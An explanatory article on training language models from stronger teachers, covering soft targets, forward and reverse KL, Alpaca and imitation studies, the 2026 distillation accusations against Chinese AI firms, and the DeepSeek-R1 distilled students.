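# Training a language model with a stronger teacher model: demonstrations, feedback and what the student learns

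## What a teacher model can give a student

A language model, called the student, can learn from the outputs of another, called the teacher. Training changes the student's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. When the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, the process is called distillation. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model to do much of what a large, expensive one does. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists two further uses: merging several specialist models into one, and teaching a model to do without extra context what it could at first do only with it.

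A student model learns only from its teacher's output, without copying the teacher's weights. That output can be a finished answer, a list of probabilities or a judgment of something the student wrote. Its form limits how much the student can learn from one example and affects whether the student can become better than its teacher.

### Next-token prediction and two ways to train it

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce, often has more than 100,000 entries. The text so far is called the prefix, and it consists of the prompt and any part of the answer already written. After the prefix "The capital of Australia is", a decent model might assign 0.95 to "Canberra", 0.03 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.02 to all other tokens combined. To write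 an answer, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to predict supplied answers token by token. At each position, the training software finds the probability p that the student gave to the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce −log p. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and one given 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, so the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability affect its weights most. The procedure is the same whether a person or another model wrote the answer. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes a known weakness of this method. During training the student only continues text it didn't write, but in use it continues its own, so one early mistake can leave it with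 a prefix unlike any it was trained on.

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, often several to the same prompt. An external source, such as a program that checks the arithmetic or a second model acting as judge, then gives each answer a reward, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely. The reward carries little information. It is one number for what may be thousands of tokens, and it doesn't identify which tokens were wrong or what they should have been. However, the method can be used even when no person or teacher model is able to write an answer that would earn the reward.

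### Four kinds of guidance

A teacher can feed either kind of training.

| Guidance | Who writes the answer | What the teacher supplies | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | Anyone | A probability for every possible next token, at each position | Probabilities |
| Demonstrations | The teacher | The answer itself | Text |
| Token scores | The student | The probability of each token the student chose | Probabilities |
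| Judgements | Usually the student | A grade, a ranking or written criticism of the whole answer | Text |

Soft targets carry the most information. In the example above, a demonstration contains only "Canberra", while the soft targets also show that "Sydney" is the most likely mistake. A token score shows only how plausible the student's choice was according to the teacher, and as Song and Zheng point out, lowering the probability of a bad token does not identify a good replacement. However, token scores apply to prefixes the student actually reaches. This is also the idea behind on-policy distillation, the general name for training in which the student writes and the teacher supplies probabilities along the way.

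The last column of the table matters a lot in practice. If a teacher is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, researchers can run it themselves and read every probability, as well as its internal activity. If it is a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the maker's service, they see only what that service returns. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, that Google's Gemini did so at version 2.5 Pro but had stopped by 3.1 Pro, and that several of OpenAI's GPT models still do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the 710 model endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many providers, and found that only 164 (23%) returned probabilities, typically for the top 20 tokens or fewer.

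A teacher's probabilities can be hard to use even when they are available. If the teacher and student split text into tokens differently, they have no common list of tokens over which to compare probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem alongside that of closed teachers, and avoids both by turning demonstrations into judgements. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5-Chat, trained a separate model to tell those answers from the student's, and used that model's score as the reward for reinforcement learning, without GPT-5-Chat grading any answers itself.

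### From soft targets to teacher-written sentences

The idea of compressing one model's knowledge into another predates chatbots. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing that a single small model could acquire the knowledge of a large collection of models. Hinton and his colleagues added a more general method and explained why it works. A trained classifier gives some probability to every wrong answer, and the relative sizes of those probabilities carry information that an ordinary label omits. For example, a classifier might give an image of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot.

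A confident teacher assigns wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and then converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing all the logits by a temperature greater than 1 makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher is nearly certain that a handwritten digit is a 2, with one chance in a million for 3 and one in a billion for 7. At temperature 20, the relative weights of 2, 3 and 7 become roughly 1, 0.50 and 0.35, which makes the wrong answers likely enough to affect training.

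On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of soft targets, because the 146-error network had none of the usual protections against overfitting. When the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they raised its bias toward answering "3" to the level that worked best on that test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the teacher's soft targets for other digits. In speech recognition, a model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of the sound frames correctly. Training on the same 3% with soft targets from a model trained on all the data raised this to 57.0%, compared with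 58.9% for training on the full set.

Language adds a complication, because a model that writes makes a long chain of predictions, each depending on the last. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation and compared two approaches. In the first, word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's soft targets at each position of an existing human translation. In the second the student should match the teacher's probabilities for entire sentences. Nobody can compute that directly, as the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so Kim and Rush put a single sentence in place of the whole distribution. Their recipe has three steps:

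1. Train a teacher.
2. Have it translate the whole training set using beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising partial sentences alive instead of committing to the likeliest word each time.
3. Train the student on those translations as if they were the human ones.

That is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and it needs only text.

In Kim and Rush's English-to-German experiments, the student had 84 million parameters and the teacher had 221 million. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. When the student took the most likely word at each step, it scored 14.7 with ordinary training, 15.4 with word-level distillation and 18.9 with sequence-level distillation. The teacher scored 17.7 when it chose words the same way and 19.5 with beam search. The sequence-level student therefore beat the teacher when both chose words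 this way, but it did not beat the teacher with beam search, whose output it had learned from.

Although the student's translations improved, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the human translations, rose from 8.2 to 22.7. Kim and Rush attribute this to the student no longer spreading its limited capacity over every acceptable translation. Its most probable translation now received 16.9% of the total probability on average, up from 0.9%.

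### Forward and reverse KL

Whether a student should spread its probability or concentrate it is also the question behind the two usual measures of distance from a teacher. Both are versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short. Writing T for the teacher's probability of a token and S for the student's, and summing over all tokens:

forward KL = Σ T · log(T / S)

reverse KL = Σ S · log(S / T)

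Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each difference by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens. The teacher's probabilities are (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so it regards the first two as about equally good and the third as nearly always wrong. The student's are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). It has settled on the first token and neglected the second. With natural logarithms:

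forward: 0.50·ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.49·ln(0.49/0.05) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.05) = −0.29 + 1.12 − 0.02 ≈ 0.81

reverse: 0.90·ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.49) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.01) = 0.53 − 0.11 + 0.08 ≈ 0.50

Almost all of the forward KL comes from the second token, where the teacher's probability is nearly ten times the student's. Forward KL weights the logarithm of that ratio by the teacher's probability, 0.49. Reverse KL inverts the ratio and weights its logarithm by the student's probability, 0.05, so the term is small and negative. Giving the second token too little probability still raises reverse KL, but only indirectly, through the surplus probability on the first token.

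A second student, with probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), covers both good tokens but puts a quarter of its probability on the bad one. Its forward KL is about 0.24 and its reverse KL about 0.60, so the two measures rank the students in opposite orders. For this reason, researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the teacher's probabilities. The distinction matters only when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, as is normal for a small student.

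Supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the teacher minimises forward KL on average, because each token appears in proportion to the probability the teacher gives it. Kim and Rush's method deliberately departs from this by using the teacher's single best sentence. Token scores relate instead to reverse KL. If each token the student picks is scored as log(T / S), the average score over the student's picks is exactly minus the reverse KL. In the example, the first student would get +2.28 for choosing the second token, which strongly encourages the right choice, but it chooses that token only one time in twenty.

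Agarwal and colleagues found that whether forward or reverse KL works better depends on the task. Reverse KL tends to avoid low-quality text but gives less varied answers. Researchers increasingly prefer reverse KL for language models, according to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026). *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) keeps reverse KL for most tokens and adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, because the student otherwise loses variety there. Forward KL did better in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), where a 546-million-parameter student learned general text prediction from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher. The student's prediction loss was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, where lower is better. But that loss is also a forward-type measure, weighted by how often tokens occur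 in real text, so it would tend to favour a student trained to cover everything and doesn't establish which student writes better answers.

### Resembling the teacher and doing the task well

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity, which is how closely a student matches its teacher, from generalization, which is how well the student does the task. A student can surpass its teacher only in generalization, and only if its fidelity is imperfect. For example, if a teacher gets 80 questions out of 100 right, a student that copies every answer also gets 80, and a student that gets 85 must disagree with the teacher on at least five.

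Stanton and colleagues found that imitating a teacher more closely helps an image classifier when the teacher is much better, but can make it less accurate when the teacher isn't. They first distilled a network into a student with the same architecture but new starting weights. As they enlarged the training set with artificial images, the student agreed with the teacher more, and its accuracy, which had been above the teacher's, fell. When the teacher was instead three networks averaged together, which was clearly better than the student, closer agreement went with slightly higher accuracy.

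The most direct test on language models is by Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025). In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, they distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation helped, especially for the smallest students. Yet on all six mathematics benchmarks, students that agreed more often with the teacher's final answers tended to score lower, although the correlation was statistically clear on only two. Student size may explain some of this, because larger students agreed with the teacher less often. The teacher's signal still mattered, since one student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9% when Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits.

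Chi and colleagues found the same split in chatbots. They trained a 14-billion-parameter student on GPT-5-Chat's answers, once by plain supervised fine-tuning and once with their learned scoring model. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with its teacher but scored lower when GPT-4o graded the answers, at 50.6 against 52.1. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, too close to the better student's score for the difference to mean much.

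## Copying a closed chatbot from its answers

A closed chatbot usually returns only text, so developers at other companies can train a model on its demonstrations and judgements but not on its soft targets or token scores. In early 2023 several academic groups tried to build chatbots from demonstrations alone. One of the first of these chatbots was Stanford University's Alpaca.

### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* to give academics a chatbot they could study, because the models that followed instructions well were closed. Their student was LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The teacher was text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

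The team started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They showed the teacher some of these as examples and had it write and answer similar instructions. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors, which cost under $100 to rent.

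Five members of the team then compared Alpaca's answers with the teacher's, without knowing which was which, on everyday requests such as writing an email or a social media post. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. This is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, because with 179 comparisons Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%, and the judges had built one of the models. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also noticed that Alpaca often made up facts, even compared with its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has not been the capital since 1974.

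OpenAI's terms of use prohibited people from using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. This was one of the team's reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic use.

### Style transferred better than competence

Other groups soon reported chatbots that nearly matched ChatGPT, and some people in the industry concluded that closed models would lose their advantage before long. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned students of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Users had already posted these conversations online or researchers had published them, so the team didn't need to query ChatGPT.

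About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The ratings rose at first as training data was added, then barely improved. Gudibande and colleagues also tested the students on factual recall, programming and multiple-choice exam questions, but training on the conversations did not make them more accurate on any of these than the models they started from.

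For a second, narrower training set, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of a benchmark called Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each student then answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Student | Before imitation | After broad conversations | After 6,000 factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
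| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the narrow set closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one. The students are unlikely to have learned enough new facts from 6,000 examples to explain these gains, since ChatGPT had written new questions for the set and the test covers a huge range of subjects. They probably got better at giving short answers from what they already knew. The format of the answers may also explain part of the drop after training on the broad conversations. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, which penalises a student that has learned to reply in paragraphs.

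The students did learn ChatGPT's style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training on the conversations, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt agreed on this 83% of the time, so the student had almost nothing left to learn about when to use lists. GPT-4 rated 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before this training, and 99% after only 20 million tokens of it. In one example, the student explained a reinforcement learning technique with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong.

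Crowd workers without expertise can easily miss such errors. The researchers had also left out programming prompts, because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the ratings didn't cover a subject in which errors are easy to expose. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', which is a reason to be cautious about later comparisons that use a model as judge, including the one in which Chi and colleagues' student matched GPT-5-Chat.

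Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the initial training on a vast amount of text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. A larger base model improved scores far more than extra imitation data did. They also warned that copying a better-informed teacher could be harmful, because a student trained to state facts it doesn't know learns to guess.

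Both studies are now dated, mainly because the demonstrations have changed. A typical ChatGPT answer in 2023 gave a conclusion and perhaps a short explanation. Since 2025, developers have also trained students on long worked solutions, in which the teacher tries an approach, checks it and corrects itself. The best-known examples are the DeepSeek-R1 students, smaller open models that became much better at mathematics and programming after fine-tuning on such text alone. Style can't explain those gains, because the answers were either right or wrong. Worked solutions plausibly help more because they teach methods that apply to many problems, while a fact such as the capital of Tanzania helps with only one question. The newer students also started from much better base models, which fits what Gudibande and colleagues found.

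### The accusations of 2026

By 2026, copying closed chatbots had become a commercial and diplomatic dispute. That February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models, in breach of its terms (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's total is nearly three times the size of Alpaca's training set. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had also used Claude as a judge, rather than as a source of demonstrations, by asking it to grade answers against a list of criteria to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

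Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying its chatbot in June. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The figure was much higher by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages in this table are each count divided by the length of its period.

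| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main uses alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning text for training its Qwen models; help with AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | Answering its own customers; saving some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Answering some of its own customers; reasoning text for training |
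| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Mostly cleaning up reasoning text it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | New answers to its own users' saved sessions; grading |

The periods are so different that we can't use the totals to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily average, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. If Moonshot passed a customer's question to Claude and showed the customer the reply, as Anthropic alleges, that counts as an exchange whether or not Moonshot kept the reply. The counts can also miss training data. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, one of the two companies without a count, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

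On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint notice about Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's list of seven companies includes all of these except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime.

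The agencies also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies said DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent acquiring data this way. If so, the figure is too low, though we can't tell from this by how much.

Public replies have come mostly from the Chinese government and from commentators. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander" (PC Gamer) and said that Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously (TechRadar). Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment in June and September (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026; Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian,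 Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Chen and Zhang, writing in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method in general, but accuses these companies of using Claude covertly, without permission and through fraudulent accounts.

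### What Anthropic measured and what it inferred

Anthropic can count the requests that reach its own servers, so the number of exchanges is the most solid part of its case. It has to infer their link to a company from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Anthropic says it is highly confident in these links, but outsiders can't check most of the underlying records.

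It is harder to tell from outside whether the answers ended up in a training set, but there is some evidence. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which looks more like data collection than ordinary use. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could read the conversations in which part of the work was done.

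The effect on the finished models is the least certain part. In February Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no measurement. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies and supports US limits on chip exports to China. It argues that people have wrongly taken the Chinese companies' progress as a sign that those limits don't work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' notice quantifies the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

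Anthropic also claims that the safeguards in Claude don't carry over to a student. But in 2023 Gudibande and colleagues found that their students produced less toxic text the more they imitated ChatGPT, because they also learned to decline requests as it did. These can both be true, because those students learned from conversations on all sorts of subjects, whereas a company that collects mainly programming and reasoning exchanges would get few refusals to copy. Some of Claude's safeguards are also separate programs that check requests, which a student couldn't learn from Claude's answers.

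### How much can text alone transfer?

Some researchers doubt that text without probabilities could make much difference to a strong developer. A small calculation shows why. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.03 as the capital of Australia. With soft targets, the student receives that number at once. With text, it can only be estimated from how often the teacher writes "Sydney", and after n answers the typical error, as a fraction of the true probability p, is

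√((1 − p) / (n · p))

The student's developer would need about 3,200 answers to the same prompt to estimate a token probability of 0.03 with a relative standard error of 10%, and about 100,000 for a probability of 0.001.

However, a student rarely needs such precise estimates for a single prefix, because learning from one text also changes its predictions on similar ones. It may not need the teacher's less likely choices at all. Kim and Rush's translation student did better with the teacher's finished sentences than with its soft targets. The DeepSeek-R1 students are even stronger evidence that text can be enough, because they were trained without teacher probabilities.

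The amount of text collected from chatbots has also grown. Gudibande and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect much from an imitation set a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data, and believed that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a set much closer to pre-training in size. Their largest set had 150 million tokens. If the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba averaged an assumed 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 150 billion, a thousand times as many. Pre-training sets have grown too, and many of those exchanges may have been repetitive or useless for training. But at that volume, the inefficiency of learning from text mostly adds to the cost of copying a model.

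A better reason to doubt the effect is that these companies can improve their models in other ways. Alibaba and DeepSeek can have their own reasoning models write worked solutions, keep the ones with correct final answers, and train on those. They can also use reinforcement learning. Claude's answers would then help only to the extent that they were better than what the company could produce itself. That advantage is probably larger for long programming jobs, where correct solutions are hard to generate and check, than for school mathematics.

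Providers can also reveal less in the text they return. Anthropic now has Claude return a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, to make the transcripts less useful for training. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves. His forecast applies only to future students, because a model that has already learned from the exchanges keeps what it learned.

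### What would settle how much a model owes to another

The best evidence would come from repeating part of the training with and without the teacher's exchanges, then comparing the resulting models on tasks with checkable answers. The developer would also need to train a third copy on the same number of exchanges from a different source, such as its own earlier model. Suppose the copy trained on the teacher's exchanges scored 80 on a programming test, the copy trained without them scored 65, and the third copy scored 77. Training on demonstrations would then have added 15 points, but only 3 of those would depend on using that particular teacher.

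Only the developer has the data to do this exactly. Its training records would help, but the share of tokens that came from the teacher is a poor guide by itself, since a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot. Anthropic could run an approximate version by fine-tuning an open-weight model on exchanges like those it observed. It reports that in its own research, fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and work with software tools. It hasn't published the scores or the number of exchanges, and without those figures nobody can apply the result to Qwen or Kimi.

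Other researchers can look for signs of the teacher in a student's writing, but a resemblance can mislead them. Chatbot answers are common on the web, and Gudibande and colleagues collected all of their broad conversations from public sources. A model could therefore sound like Claude, or even call itself Claude, though its developer never sent Claude a request.

A deliberate mark would be more convincing evidence. Taori and colleagues put a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, into the text of Alpaca's public demo so that others could recognise it with some probability. A company could watermark only the answers it gives to suspicious accounts. If a new model later showed that pattern, there would be good reason to think it had been trained on those answers, because the pattern would be unlikely to come from ordinary web text.

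## Learning to reason from worked solutions: the DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on reasoning of this kind. Unlike Alpaca's developers, DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it could run the teacher on any problem as often as it liked, keep the full reasoning and discard failed attempts.

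### How DeepSeek made 800,000 demonstrations

The teacher had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company first fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter base model on a few thousand worked solutions. It then trained the model with rewards, mostly for correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. By the end of this stage, the model generated thousands of tokens when solving a hard problem.

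This intermediate model wrote the reasoning demonstrations before DeepSeek had finished training R1. It produced several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, a procedure known as rejection sampling. A program checked the answers where simple rules were enough. For some other problems, DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chatbot, compared the solution with a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because it was hard to read. This left about 600,000 solutions. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of them from V3's training set.

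The dataset contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as much text as Gudibande and colleagues' largest imitation set. Creating it took about 5,000 GPU hours, worth roughly $10,000, while training R1 and the experimental model that preceded it took 142,000 GPU hours.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, making two or three passes through the whole set. It used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the percentage of questions each student answered correctly on two tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each.

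| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| R1 (finished) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 |
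| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3 | 49.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the competition problems, but on the science questions its score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, since a method of working can't supply chemistry the model never learned. The scores don't isolate the effect of size, because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

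The 32B student also came very close to its actual teacher, the intermediate model that wrote the solutions. The teacher scored 74.0 on AIME, a difference of less than half a problem. DeepSeek's own large base model, fine-tuned on the same 800,000 examples, scored 78.1, slightly above the teacher. One possible reason is that it trained only on the teacher's successes, though four points is only about one problem on a 30-problem test.

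### Teaching compared with practice

DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could learn by practice, as R1 had, without a teacher. It trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million attempts. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, well below the 72.6 of the student that had learned from demonstrations. The gap was also large on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (40.2 against 57.2), but small on the easier MATH-500 problems (91.6 against 94.3).

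Practice is slow on hard problems because the model learns only from differences between its own attempts. DeepSeek's algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group here is the 16 attempts at one question. If all of them are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that 16 attempts include a correct one is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, whereas a demonstration always contains a correct solution.

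However, the score of 47 also depends on how DeepSeek ran the practice. *DAPO* (2025) reached only 30 with the same base model and a plain version of the algorithm. After several changes, it reached 50 in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used. The last change, which raised the score from 42 to 50, replaced groups of attempts that carried no signal with new ones. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) then reported an even better result on this model.

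Alibaba's Qwen team trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning and described it as comparable to R1, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025). Later tests put it somewhat behind R1, but it is far better than the 32B model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. QwQ-32B doesn't clearly show that reinforcement learning works better than learning from a teacher, because the Qwen team may have fine-tuned it on demonstrations first, as DeepSeek did with R1.

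The comparison shows that copying a much better model's solutions was a cheap and effective way to improve a 32B model in early 2025. It doesn't show that demonstrations can replace practice, because the solutions came from a model about 20 times larger that had learned through practice, and that training had to be paid for first. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion, and expected that going beyond the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of the students' training to show what distillation could do by itself, but thought that adding it could improve them substantially.

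### Which questions and answers worked best

All six students trained on the same filtered set, so we can't tell from their scores which parts of DeepSeek's recipe mattered. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out. In each, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. They changed one part of the recipe at a time, keeping the best version of each before moving to the next.

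The source of the questions made the biggest difference. When R1 wrote all the answers, the best set of programming questions gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst gave 21.6. It didn't matter much whether people or models had written the questions. Combining more sources didn't help either, as the two best programming sources gave a score of 41.3 and sixteen gave 36.4. Choosing harder questions, or those that drew longer answers from a model, added about 4 to 6 points over a random choice in mathematics and programming. Guha and colleagues could also collect 16 different answers to each question without losing accuracy, which made the dataset much easier to enlarge.

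Filtering the answers made almost no difference to the students' scores. For mathematics, the researchers generated 63,200 answers and compared several ways of choosing half of them. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6, training on the half chosen after a GPT model had checked the answers gave 40.0, and training on all of them gave 41.9. In all three subjects, no filter helped clearly enough to justify discarding data.

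This is surprising, given how much care DeepSeek took to remove wrong answers. One likely reason is that filtering for correctness removes more of the hard problems, which are the useful ones. A solution with a wrong final answer can also contain many good steps. Li, Cao and colleagues found in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) that training on incorrect solutions did little harm, but that the structure of the long solutions was critical. This suggests that the student mostly learns when to check its work or try another approach, and already knows enough mathematics to carry out the individual steps. Wrong answers would probably do more harm when the aim is to teach facts.

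Guha and colleagues also compared three teachers and found that the one with the highest test scores did not produce the best students. R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on a programming test, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of engineering entrance exam questions. Students trained on QwQ-32B's answers averaged 44.2 with either programming or mathematics training questions, while students trained on R1's answers averaged 42.3 and 41.6 respectively. These differences are larger than the noise in the tests, but they come from a single student model, which belongs to the same Qwen family as QwQ.

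The group then used QwQ-32B as the teacher to make 1.2 million examples and trained OpenThinker3-7B on them. This student averaged 55.3 on twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's 7B student. Part of that gain may come from the larger dataset and the different starting model.

### Small students and long solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that small models learn better from short solutions than from long ones, although DeepSeek's 1.5B student seems to show that even very small models benefit from long solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, they fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on answers to 7,500 mathematics problems, once with long reflective solutions and once with short ones. All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with the short solutions, and all five larger students did better with the long ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B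 averaged 34.2 after short solutions and 27.0 after long ones, while Qwen2.5-32B averaged 59.3 and 73.0. A different teacher wrote each kind of solution, so length may not be the only cause. A mixture of one long solution to four short ones worked better for the 3B models than either kind alone.

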